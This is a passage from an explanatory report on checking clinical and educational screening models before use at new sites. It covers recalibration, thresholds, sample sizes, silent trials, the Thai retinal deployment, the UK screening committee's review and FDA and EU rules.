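2. The prevalence odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 at the old site and 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 at the new one, a ratio of 0.184.
3. The new odds are 0.429 × 0.184 = 0.079, which is a risk of about 7%.

The correction leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. The site needs no labelled images if it already knows its prevalence, but an imprecise prevalence estimate makes the corrected risk imprecise too. If a survey of 500 people finds 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval for prevalence runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%, and the corrected risk could be anywhere from 4% to 13%.

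With labelled local records, a site can fit a more flexible correction, log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds). The number *a* raises or lowers all the risks, and a *b* below 1 makes them less extreme. Neither adjustment can correct a model that predicts risks too high for one kind of patient and too low for another.

### A Dutch readmission model

Three hospitals in the Netherlands use Pacmed Critical, a commercial model that helps doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care by predicting readmission or death within seven days. The maker normally trains a separate version on each hospital's own records. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for the maker, tested whether one shared version could replace the separate ones. They used records of 44,837 patients from Maasstad in Rotterdam and from OLVG and Amsterdam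 UMC in Amsterdam, and trained the shared version on those from Maasstad and OLVG.

| Tested at | Own model, AUROC | The other two hospitals' models | Shared model (Maasstad and OLVG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.692 and 0.705 | 0.709 |
| OLVG | 0.740 | 0.689 and 0.710 | 0.740 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.765 | 0.697 and 0.705 | 0.711 |

The shared model matched the local ones at the two hospitals that had supplied its data. At Amsterdam UMC it scored only slightly above a model from a single outside hospital and 0.054 below the local model.

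Most of this loss involved heart surgery patients, who made up about half of the patients at Amsterdam UMC. Maasstad does not perform heart surgery, and OLVG uses less invasive techniques. Local rules also govern when these patients enter and leave intensive care. The shared model overestimated their risk threefold but was almost exactly right for everyone else. The last column shows approximately what would happen if Amsterdam UMC applied the prevalence correction to make the overall average right, based on each group's average risk.

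| Patients at Amsterdam UMC | Observed | Shared model's average prediction | After a single correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.9% | 8.1% | 5.9% |
| Heart surgery | 2.2% | 6.8% | about 5% |
| Others | 9.2% | 9.3% | about 7% |

The correction would make the average predicted risk accurate, but the predictions for heart-surgery patients would still be more than twice their true risk. It would also underestimate the risk for other patients, which is the more dangerous error when a doctor is deciding whether someone can safely be discharged.

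A separate correction for each group should work much better, and might also restore part of the AUROC. Within each group, the shared model ranked patients nearly as well as the local one (0.759 against 0.773 for heart-surgery patients, and 0.666 against 0.681 for other patients). Its overall AUROC was much lower because it ranked heart-surgery patients too high relative to everyone else. Dam and colleagues deliberately left the models uncalibrated, so they did not test this correction.

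Retraining can do more, but it needs more data. In an earlier test of the same product at another hospital, local retraining raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.79. Dam and colleagues estimate that training their 52-feature model requires 7,300 to 8,800 patients, enough for ten readmissions or deaths per feature. They also describe retraining at each hospital as slow and costly.

### Thresholds for tuberculosis software

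Chest X-ray software for tuberculosis gives each image a score, and a screening programme sends everyone who scores above a threshold for a laboratory test of their sputum. The World Health Organization recommends such software but sets no universal threshold, so national programmes choose their own, balancing missed cases against the number of tests they can afford.

Whether a new threshold solves the problem depends on how the scores have changed. Suppose that, where the model was developed, scores average 0 for people without tuberculosis and 2 for people with it, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

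| Situation | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1.0 | 84% | 84% |
| New X-ray machine raises all scores by 0.5 | 1.0 | 93% | 69% |
| Same machine, new threshold | 1.5 | 84% | 84% |
| Lung scars raise only non-cases' scores, by 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 50% |
| Same scars, new threshold | 2.0 | 50% | 84% |

The new threshold fully corrects the effect of the machine but cannot correct the effect of the scars, which have made the scores of people with and without tuberculosis more similar and lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76. The model would need retraining to distinguish scars from active disease, if the images allow that distinction.

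Former miners in southern Africa are a likely example, since many have silicosis, lung scarring caused by inhaled dust. *The Case for Local AI Development* argues that international products tend to perform worse in such populations and usually harm marginalised groups most, and it favours developing software locally. A single national threshold may also be wrong for former miners if the programme set it using data from the general public.

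### When a site has few labels

Setting a threshold takes fewer records than retraining, but those records must include enough positive cases. If 1% of the people screened have tuberculosis, a programme has to run about 10,000 sputum tests to find the 100 cases needed for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity. The Dutch hospital would need about 4,500 heart-surgery patients to observe 100 readmissions or deaths. Clinics with few doctors or laboratories, which have the most to gain from a screening model, are the least able to collect these test results and outcomes.

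Some checks need no labels. A programme can run the software on local X-rays and choose the threshold that flags as many people as its laboratory can test. This controls the workload but does not show how many cases the software misses. Dam and colleagues also trained a separate network to measure how unusual each patient was compared with the training data. All their models did worse on the most unusual 1%, so a hospital could warn doctors not to rely on the prediction for those patients. A model can still be wrong about patients who look ordinary, for instance if local discharge rules change what the label means.

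Routine use produces labels mostly for people the model has flagged. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, and the software flags 3,000 people, including 90 of the cases. Sputum tests on those 3,000 would find the 90 cases but none of the 10 the software missed. To estimate how many it misses, the programme would also have to test a random sample of the other 7,000, which would find about one case for every 700 tests.

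## What should be shown before a screening model is used somewhere new?

A site that can label only a few records should plan its evaluation before collecting them, so that none are wasted. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out an order that would suit most screening models: internal validation, external validation, a silent run on current patients, an early study of how staff use the model, a randomised trial, and then surveillance. Tests on stored data come first because they are cheap and cannot harm anyone.

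### Defining the decision

Developers and users first have to agree on what the model is for. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what they should settle: who will receive the output, when the model will run, what information it will have by then, what action will follow and how staff will handle errors. The answers determine whom the model should be tested on and which mistakes matter most. A school can tolerate many false alarms if flagged children only take a second reading test, but not if they are moved to a special class.

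A model can use only inputs that are available when it makes its prediction. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts before surgery whether a patient will die within 28 days. Such a model cannot use measurements from the operation, although a stored dataset may well contain them. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers to choose the threshold with clinicians and patient groups.

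### Separating the data and freezing the model

All of one person's records must go in either the training data or the test data, or the model may score well by recognising people. Developers should also hold out whole sites for testing. Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip fracture model that had an AUROC of 0.78 on randomly held-out X-rays from the same hospitals. When researchers matched test patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body-mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on details such as the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Unlike age and falls, the make of the scanner is not a risk factor for fracture, but a model that relies on it can still score well on a random split because the same scanners appear in the training and test data.

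Before the final test, the developer should freeze the model, the threshold and the steps that prepare the input. If a clinic has 20 cases and lowers the threshold until the model catches 19, it can report a sensitivity of 95%. But it chose the threshold to produce that figure, and the model may do worse on the next 20 cases. A site that needs its own threshold should set it on one group of people and test it on another.

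### Testing the people the model will meet

The test should include everyone who attends over some period, as the comparison of retinal systems in London did. Existing datasets can be more selective. Riley and colleagues point out that UK Biobank, a large British health study, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its data leaves a model's performance in younger and older people uncertain.

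Each person's result then needs to be compared with a reference standard, the best available assessment of whether the person has the condition. The assessors should not see the model's output, because it could influence their judgement. They also have to assess at least a random sample of the people the model did not flag. If the site has enough records, a model trained on them provides a useful comparison.

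### How many people the test needs

For an expected sensitivity p and a 95% confidence interval that extends d to either side, the number of cases needed is

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / d)².

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.03, this gives 0.0475 × 4,268, or about 203 cases. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of cases by the prevalence to find the number of people to screen. At 2% prevalence, finding 203 cases requires screening about 10,150 people.

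| Margin around a sensitivity of 95% | Cases | People at 10% prevalence | People at 2% | People at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 203 | 2,030 | 10,150 | 20,300 |
| ±5 points | 73 | 730 | 3,650 | 7,300 |

Whittle and colleagues generally suggest an interval no more than 10 points wide, which corresponds to the second row. An interval that size may be too wide for a serious disease. If a model caught 69 of 73 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 87% to 98%.

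The number of cases needed also depends on the sensitivity the planners expect. If the true sensitivity is 85%, a study needs 545 cases for a margin of 3 points, and one with only 203 would have a margin of about 5 points.

Each subgroup that needs a separate estimate must have 203 cases. At 2% prevalence, three equally large language groups would require 30,450 people in total. If one group made up only a tenth of those attending, the programme would have to screen 101,500 consecutive people to find 203 cases in that group. Recruiting extra people from that group, or combining data from several sites, would be more practical.

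The sample must also be large enough to estimate measures other than sensitivity. An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 cases and 100 non-cases, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider this a starting point, but object that it doesn't account for the model or the setting. They recommend calculating the sample size needed for each important measure and using the largest. Their example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as 43% of them do.

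| Measure to estimate precisely | People | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold | 407 | 175 |
| Ratio of observed to expected cases | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 949 | 408 |

The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough, and is 1 for a well-calibrated model. To show what happens in small studies, Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0% to about 30% across the tests.

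The two kinds of guidance are compatible, because Whittle and colleagues intend their formulas for sensitivity and similar measures to supplement the earlier calculations. A programme should therefore run both and use the larger sample size. In the screening example, a sample of 10,150 people with 203 cases would give the ratio of observed to expected cases to within about 15%, which may be enough for deciding whom to flag but not for telling people their risk. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* offers another approach, which also considers the expected gain in net benefit from a larger study.

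All these numbers hold only if the data are complete. If a fifth of the images are unusable, the programme has to screen about 12,700 people to get 10,150 with usable images.

### What the results should include

A model's predictions can be accurate on average but poorly calibrated for some levels of risk. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted, and calibration was good for risks up to 15%, but the model overestimated risks above 20%. The researchers therefore ask for a smooth calibration curve across the whole range, with a confidence interval. Many studies instead divide patients into ten groups and plot one point for each, which can hide errors within a group.

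Predictive values need intervals too. If the model in the sample-size example has a specificity of 90%, its positive predictive value is 16%, with a margin of about 2 percentage points.

Results should also count the inputs the model could not process. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* found that different readers judged between 3% and 27% of retinal images ungradable, and it cites evidence that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. If a model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% on usable images, but 20% of images are unusable among cases and non-cases alike, it correctly identifies only 76% of all cases and 72% of all non-cases.

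| What happens to people with unusable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers leave them out of the results | 95% | 90% |
| The programme does not follow them up | 76% | 92% |
| The programme refers them all | 96% | 72% |

A site needs the results in the second or third row, depending on its policy, but a published study may give only those in the first. If disease spoils the images, as cataracts do in retinal photographs, the losses in the second row will be larger.

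Finally, the results should include figures for each important subgroup and site, with confidence intervals. A figure of 90% on its own might reassure readers without reason if its interval runs from 60% to 100%, which means the study was too small to judge the model in that group.

### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the frozen model runs on live data without staff seeing its predictions. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, explains that they can reveal failures that tests on stored data miss. For example, test results may arrive too late for the model to use, or a hospital system may leave a field blank. A silent trial also measures how many alerts staff would receive and how often the model is run on types of patients it was not built for.

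A silent run is also the last chance to measure accuracy before staff act on the predictions and change the outcomes. The site can use records from the run to adjust the model, but then needs new records to test the adjusted version.

Silent trials are becoming more common but have no agreed method. According to *STEP*, a recent review found 75 of them in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same review found large differences in how researchers ran the trials and judged the results. Knowing that a model has "passed a silent trial" is therefore of little use without knowing what the trial measured.

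### A retinal model in Thai clinics

Google researchers tested a model for diabetic retinopathy on 25,326 gradable stored images from Thailand's national screening programme. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) later studied what happened when nurses used such a model with patients, observing and interviewing nurses at 11 Thai clinics over eight months.

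The clinics had good reason to want the model. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the model could in principle return a result within ten minutes and was over 90% accurate in earlier tests.

In the clinics, however, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had set it to refuse photographs below a certain quality, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed no disease, and spent time retaking or editing them. The internet connection caused further delays.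 Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

None of these problems would have lowered a sensitivity calculated on gradable stored images. A silent run could have revealed the rejection rate and the slow uploads, but not the missed work or the nurses' frustration, because nobody would have acted on the output. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team responded by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records, so that a rejected image no longer meant an automatic referral. Beede also found that nurses could identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner.

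*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger, later study at nine primary care sites. The study analysed results from 7,651 patients whom the model had screened in real time, while specialists checked every image for safety.

| Vision-threatening retinopathy | Model | Specialists who checked the images |
|---|---|---|
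| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 91.4% (87.1% to 95.0%) | 84.8% (79.4% to 90.0%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 95.4% (94.1% to 96.7%) | 95.5% (94.1% to 96.7%) |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The model was therefore accurate in real clinics too, but the programme referred 31.5% of patients because it also sent people to a specialist for ungradable images or poor eyesight. A clinic could not have predicted that workload from the model's specificity alone. The study also excluded anyone whose eyes the nurses could not photograph at all.

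### Outcomes and monitoring

A site also needs to know whether using the model improves people's outcomes, which researchers could not establish for Wisconsin's dropout warnings. Randomly assigning some clinics or schools to use the model and others to continue as before would give the clearest answer, but such trials are rare and, according to *AI as an intervention*, expensive. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States for clinical effectiveness.

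Monitoring has to continue after a successful trial because populations and practices change. Van Calster and colleagues describe models for kidney injury that researchers built on 2003 records of American veterans and followed until 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed this growing overestimation.

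A site can track the share of people flagged and the share of unusable inputs every week without labels. A sudden jump in either may point to a new camera or a software update. The site still needs periodic reference assessments, including some for unflagged people, to detect a loss of sensitivity. It should also decide in advance what result would make it stop using the model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

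### Is external validation the right standard?

Many researchers treat external validation as the main test of whether a model is ready for use. *TRIAGE* calls it a "primary safety requirement" in high-stakes settings, because a model's score may depend on one hospital's scanners or record-keeping. *From bedside to bench* describes it as essential for any tool meant for use beyond its original setting. Riley and colleagues argue that each good result in a different population makes success in an untested one more likely.

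Youssef and colleagues argue that testing on a few external datasets cannot establish that a model generalises. Researchers usually choose such datasets because they are available, so the data may not resemble those from the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also rely on what Youssef and colleagues call operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care rather than a patient's biology. Because care differs so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in all three. They therefore prefer recurring local tests, with hospitals adapting the model when its performance falls.

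Their argument is strongest for models that use hospital records. It applies less directly to a retinal photograph, although cameras and clinic routines also vary. It also leaves practical difficulties:

- **Small numbers.** A clinic that screens 1,000 people a year at 2% prevalence sees 20 cases. If the model catches 19, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 75% to nearly 100%. The clinic would need ten years to collect 203 cases, and a school with three dyslexic pupils a year would need nearly 70.
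- **Money and staff.** McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports on a survey of 2,425 US hospitals. Among those that used predictive models, 61% had checked their accuracy and 44% had checked for bias. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do both. Rural and poorer hospitals often bought products designed for other populations.
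- **The effects of use.** After deployment, a fall in measured accuracy may mean that the model has got worse or that staff have prevented the events it predicted.

Youssef and colleagues partly answer the first objection by noting that even a little local data can help adapt a model. They cite a model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first weeks of the pandemic. But adapting a model with a small sample is easier than proving with the same sample that the model rarely misses a case.

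The two sides agree that one external test proves little. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls it "outdated and misinformed" for journals to reject every new model that lacks an external test. Such a rule encourages researchers to run small or unrepresentative tests just to get published. Van Calster and colleagues add that the rule may lead researchers to report only a favourable result.

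The most workable approach for a small clinic or school is to share the testing with the developer. The developer can supply results from many varied sites, which a small site could never collect, and the site can check for gross failures. With 1,000 people, the site can measure the share of unusable inputs to within about 2.5 percentage points and check whether the share of people the model flags is far from what the developer predicted. Several clinics or schools with similar equipment and populations could then pool their cases to estimate sensitivity.

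### Weighting the evidence by similarity

A site that relies on results from elsewhere needs to know how far they apply to its own patients. It can estimate this by giving more weight to test patients who resemble its own population. Suppose 80% of a study's cases are younger people and 20% are older, and the model detects 95% of the younger cases and 80% of the older ones, for an overall sensitivity of 92%. At a clinic where half the cases are older, each younger case in the study should count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each older case 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, which gives a sensitivity of 87.5%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on the 20% of cases who are older. A hundred cases weighted this way give about as much precision as 64 unweighted ones.

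Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, extend this idea to many characteristics at once. If the model will stay in the hospitals that developed it, they weight the external patients to resemble those hospitals' own patients. If it will be used in the external hospital, they do not reweight the patients, but report results separately for those who resemble the training data and those who do not.

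To measure similarity, they train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the data from them. The reconstruction error is larger for patients unlike those in the training data, so it shows how unusual a patient is. The network needs no diagnoses from the new site, and a developer can share it without sharing the original patients' records.

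One study used data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. It trained a logistic regression on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. The model did worse at four of the five than in internal validation. Weighting the patients to resemble the training data reduced or removed the gap at three of these four, which suggests that differences between patients explained much of it. A clear gap remained at the other one, so the model may have had a problem there that patient differences don't explain. At all five hospitals, prediction errors were larger for unusual patients than for others.

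That last result is less clear than it looks, because the researchers measured error mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Even perfect predictions get a higher, and therefore worse, score when deaths are more common. If everyone in a group has a 2% risk of death and the model predicts exactly 2%, its Brier score is about 0.02. If the risk and the prediction are both 8%, the score is about 0.07. If unusual patients were also sicker, the model would score worse on them without being at fault. Each hospital had only about 45 to 80 deaths, so results for its subgroups are imprecise.

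Youssef and colleagues had already objected that there was no validated measure of similarity between populations, and that two hospitals with similar patients may work very differently. An autoencoder does not solve the second problem. Weighting children by age and vital signs, for example, would not have corrected for the local rules on intensive care that affected the Dynamic Criticality Index. Similarity weighting can help a site decide whether outside evidence is relevant, but the site still has to test the model on its own patients.

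### What a new language or script adds

A model for reading, writing or speech also needs a new reference test when it moves to another language. Suppose a programme labels children as poor readers if they are in the lowest 10% for words read per minute. In the first language, children average 50 words with a standard deviation of 15, so the cutoff is about 31. In the second, which has longer words, they average 40 with a standard deviation of 12, so the cutoff should be about 25. If the programme kept the old cutoff, it would label 23% of the children as poor readers and measure the model's sensitivity against wrong labels. The new norms should come from children with similar schooling in the language. Children who are learning it as a second language may need separate norms.

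Native speakers should label the recordings or written pages, because an outsider may mistake a dialect pronunciation or a regional letter shape for an error. At least two should label the same sample independently. If they often disagree, even a good model will have lower measured accuracy, so a lower score in one language may reflect inconsistent labels, as it could for the children's stories in isiXhosa.

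The programme also has to show that the task measures the same thing in both languages. Dictation, for example, tests different skills in Turkish and Chinese. Researchers can check whether task scores correlate with an independent reading assessment as strongly in the new language as in the old one. They can also compare children who read equally well for their age in each language, to see whether a new threshold is enough or the programme needs a new task or a retrained model.

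Such a study is expensive because specialists have to assess children individually. At 10% prevalence, estimating a sensitivity of 95% to within 3 points would require assessing about 2,030 children, or roughly 6,000 hours of work at three hours each. Assessing every flagged child and a random sample of the others would reduce the work but make the estimate less precise. School districts that teach in the same language could share the cost and the results.

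## What do regulators and screening bodies require?

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a screening model. A screening body advises whether a public programme should use it, and usually wants more evidence. The eight retinal systems tested in London all had or were awaiting a European CE mark, which allows a company to sell a device, but England's eye screening programme still relies on human graders alone.

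### The UK review of retinal software

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers and the NHS in all four UK countries on population screening. It considered adding automated grading to diabetic eye screening, but a review found insufficient evidence for widespread use (UK National Screening Committee, 2021). In a later position statement, the committee asked for evidence of accuracy on stored images, with checks for bias by ethnicity, age and sex, and for prospective studies of workload and the wider effects on patients.

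In 2024 the UK National Screening Committee received a new proposal for England, in which software would replace the first human grader. People would grade only the images that the software flagged or could not read, plus a random 10% of those it cleared. The committee's external review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (25 March 2026), assesses this proposal against the committee's criteria. The reviewers searched for studies published since 2020 and prioritised those from the UK and similar countries.

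| Criterion | Articles included | Articles prioritised | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72 | 7 | met for some systems |
| Clinical effect | 11 | 5 | not met |
| Cost-effectiveness | 0 | 0 | not met |

The seven accuracy studies made 25 comparisons between software and human graders, some of which tested the same system at several thresholds. The software's sensitivity was at least similar to the graders' in 16 comparisons, but its specificity was lower in 13 of those and at least similar in only three. Scotland already uses the iGradingM software for first grading, but in the one Scottish study it was less sensitive than human graders in detecting the presence of any retinopathy.

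Only the London study reported comparative accuracy for referable disease by grade, age and ethnicity. Three of its eight systems (EyeArt, NEC and Eyecheckup) had a sensitivity comparable to that of human graders, including across age and ethnic groups. The reviewers did not assess the other five for fairness because their sensitivity was already too low. They judged the three favourably on sensitivity alone, so EyeArt's higher false-alarm rate among Black patients did not count against it. This is defensible as long as a person checks every flagged image.

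### Why accuracy was not enough

The London comparison probably made the human graders look more accurate than they were. A second grader normally sees only a random 10% of the images in which the first grader found no disease, so most of the first grader's misses stay in the records as healthy eyes.

Suppose 1,000 people have referable disease and the first grader misses 50 of them. A second look at 10% of the misses recovers 5, so the records show 955 cases, of which the first grader found 950, an apparent sensitivity of 99.5% instead of 95%. Now suppose the software finds 970 of the 1,000, including 40 of the 50 that the grader missed. If those 40 include 4 of the 5 recovered cases, the software is recorded as finding 934 of 955, or 97.8%, and its other 36 correct detections are counted as false alarms. It therefore appears less sensitive than the grader, although its true sensitivity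 is higher, at 97%.

This bias works against the software, so it cannot explain why the reviewers stopped short of supporting routine use. Their reason was that nobody had compared a complete pathway that starts with software to one that starts with a person. Changing the first step can affect the next. If the software flags 98% of cases and the human graders who check its flags confirm 97% of those, the pathway finds 95% of cases. If the graders become quicker to dismiss flags because so many are false, and confirm only 94%, the pathway finds 92%. Testing the software alone would not detect this loss.

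The evidence on clinical effect came from four before-and-after studies in Spain and the United States. They measured attendance, referrals and follow-up appointments, but not vision or quality of life. None sampled patients at random, two had no concurrent control group, and three did not adjust properly for other differences between the groups. The reviewers found no UK study of cost-effectiveness published since 2020. They excluded five cost-effectiveness studies from Brazil, China and the United States because their costs would be a poor guide to costs in the NHS.

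The reviewers acknowledge that a randomised trial might not settle the clinical question, because retinopathy progresses slowly and the UK programmes already miss few people whose sight is at risk. If one in 1,000 screened people would lose sight during a trial and the software raised that to 1.2 in 1,000, the trial would need about 430,000 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. England screened just over a million people in 2020/21. The reviewers therefore suggest that comparative accuracy may be a reasonable substitute for evidence on sight loss, which makes the missing comparison of whole pathways more important.

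The reviewers recommend an in-service evaluation, a trial within the working programme. The software could replace the first grader or act as a filter, leaving that grader only the images it had flagged or could not read. Either version of the trial should measure costs, workload, the behaviour of the next grader, and accuracy by screening centre, age, sex and ethnicity. The reviewers also want continued monitoring, because software updates can change accuracy.

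They suggest rechecking more than 10% of the images the software clears, at least at first. If the software cleared 50,000 people, 40 of whom had referable disease, a 10% recheck would find about four of them, too few to compare ethnic groups. Rechecking half would find about 20.

The review has weaknesses. It was a rapid review in which a single reviewer did most of the work and a second checked about 20%. It also relies heavily on evidence from one London programme, and its patient and public advisers asked for more information from other regions.

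### What the committee decided

The reviewers' support for a trial run is not a decision by the committee. In May, the UK National Screening Committee opened a public consultation on the review and restated that it does not recommend automated grading (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The consultation closed on 3 August 2026, and an updated recommendation was to follow. As of late November, the committee had not announced one in the newest posts on its blog (UK National Screening Committee, 2026).

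The committee applies similar demands to proposals that do not involve AI. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Minutes published of UK NSC June 2026 meeting* (2026), members declined to recommend population screening for chronic lung disease because no robust evidence showed that it would reduce illness or deaths, or improve quality of life.

Some of the missing evidence is beginning to appear. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported retinal screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up. Attendance is better evidence of a health benefit than accuracy is, but it does not show that anyone kept their sight. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England has begun a £10 million trial of AI-assisted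 breast screening tools that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### Device law in the United States and Europe

In the United States, a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most software that screens for disease. Before the FDA authorised the retinal system IDx-DR in 2018, its maker ran a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system had to exceed a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, and it reached 87.2% and 90.7%. Those targets applied only to that trial, and there is no general minimum for screening models. For most AI devices, the company instead shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a prospective trial.

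In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It advises companies to test on data from several sites that represent the intended patients, and to report results by characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity. Companies must follow the underlying device law but not the guidance, although ignoring the guidance may delay an application. The law concerns the use for which a company seeks authorisation in the United States, so a clinic in Thailand cannot infer from an American authorisation that the system will work with its own patients and cameras.

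The FDA can also approve a company's plan for future changes in advance. The plan specifies what the company will change, how it will test the new version and which results would stop its release. This could make local adjustment easier, since an approved plan can cover changes that differ between sites.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and comes closer to explicitly addressing the problem of new populations. It classifies most AI medical devices that need an outside assessment as high-risk, which adds to their providers' existing duties under device law. Providers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the geographical and behavioural setting where people will use the system. They must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions, including for specific groups where appropriate. The Act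 sets no minimum number of cases per group and no minimum sensitivity, so a provider could call a dataset representative even if it contained too few cases to detect a failure in a small group.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to listed uses such as education from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The original date for education has passed, so anyone relying on the Act would need to check whether the postponement covers their system.

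The World Health Organization's 2023 publication *Regulatory Considerations on Artificial Intelligence for Health* recommends external validation on data that represent the population and setting of intended use, with stronger clinical evidence for riskier tools. The WHO has no power to approve or ban a model, so this advice binds a company only where a government or buyer adopts it. It matters most in countries whose own regulators have few staff to assess software.

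### Rules on reporting and rules on performance

A study can follow every reporting rule and still describe a bad model. Researchers and standards bodies have written four documents that developers often cite as if they certified quality. Only one of them, BS 30440, is designed for certifying a product.

| Document | Purpose | What it asks about populations |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | reporting studies of prediction models | how development and test data differ, and results for key subgroups |
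| STARD-AI (2025) | reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy | where the data came from, and any bias or limits on generalising |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | judging the quality of prediction studies | whether participants, data and outcomes fit the intended use |
| BS 30440 (2023) | auditing health AI products | evidence of benefit, safe performance and fair results across groups |

Journals may require authors to follow the TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI reporting guidelines, neither of which sets a minimum sensitivity. If a model detects 60% of cases in one language group and 95% in another, authors meet the reporting requirement by disclosing both figures, and readers can then reject the model.

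PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge how far to trust such figures. The study of photographed handwriting in Israel would raise concerns under it because the study probably had data leakage. Complete reporting would make this flaw easier to see but would not make the AUROC more credible.

BS 30440, from the British Standards Institution, goes further because an independent auditor can check a product against it. The standard is voluntary unless a buyer writes it into a contract. A certificate would not replace local validation, because the auditor examines the supplier's evidence, not how the product performs on a particular clinic's future patients.

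### What companies disclose

Public documents often omit the facts that a new site needs. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 18.4% gave their age. A later audit of 1,012 devices, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), scored each summary on 17 points of disclosure and found an average score of 3.3.

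Public information about where devices were tested is also scarce. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found no public report of multi-site testing for 93 of 130 devices. That count is old, and the FDA has now authorised about ten times as many devices as the study covered.

These audits cover only public information. Companies may have given the FDA subgroup results that the summaries leave out, so the absence of race from a summary does not prove that nobody tested for differences. But a hospital choosing a product cannot use any such results unless it can persuade the supplier to release them. For instance, without the age and ethnicity of the test patients, it cannot reweight a published sensitivity to match its own population.

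### Who approves a model that screens pupils?

Software that predicts dropout or flags weak readers generally needs no approval comparable to that for a medical device. A dyslexia model could count as a medical device if its maker claims that it diagnoses a disorder, but the maker may avoid device law by describing the same model as a reading check.

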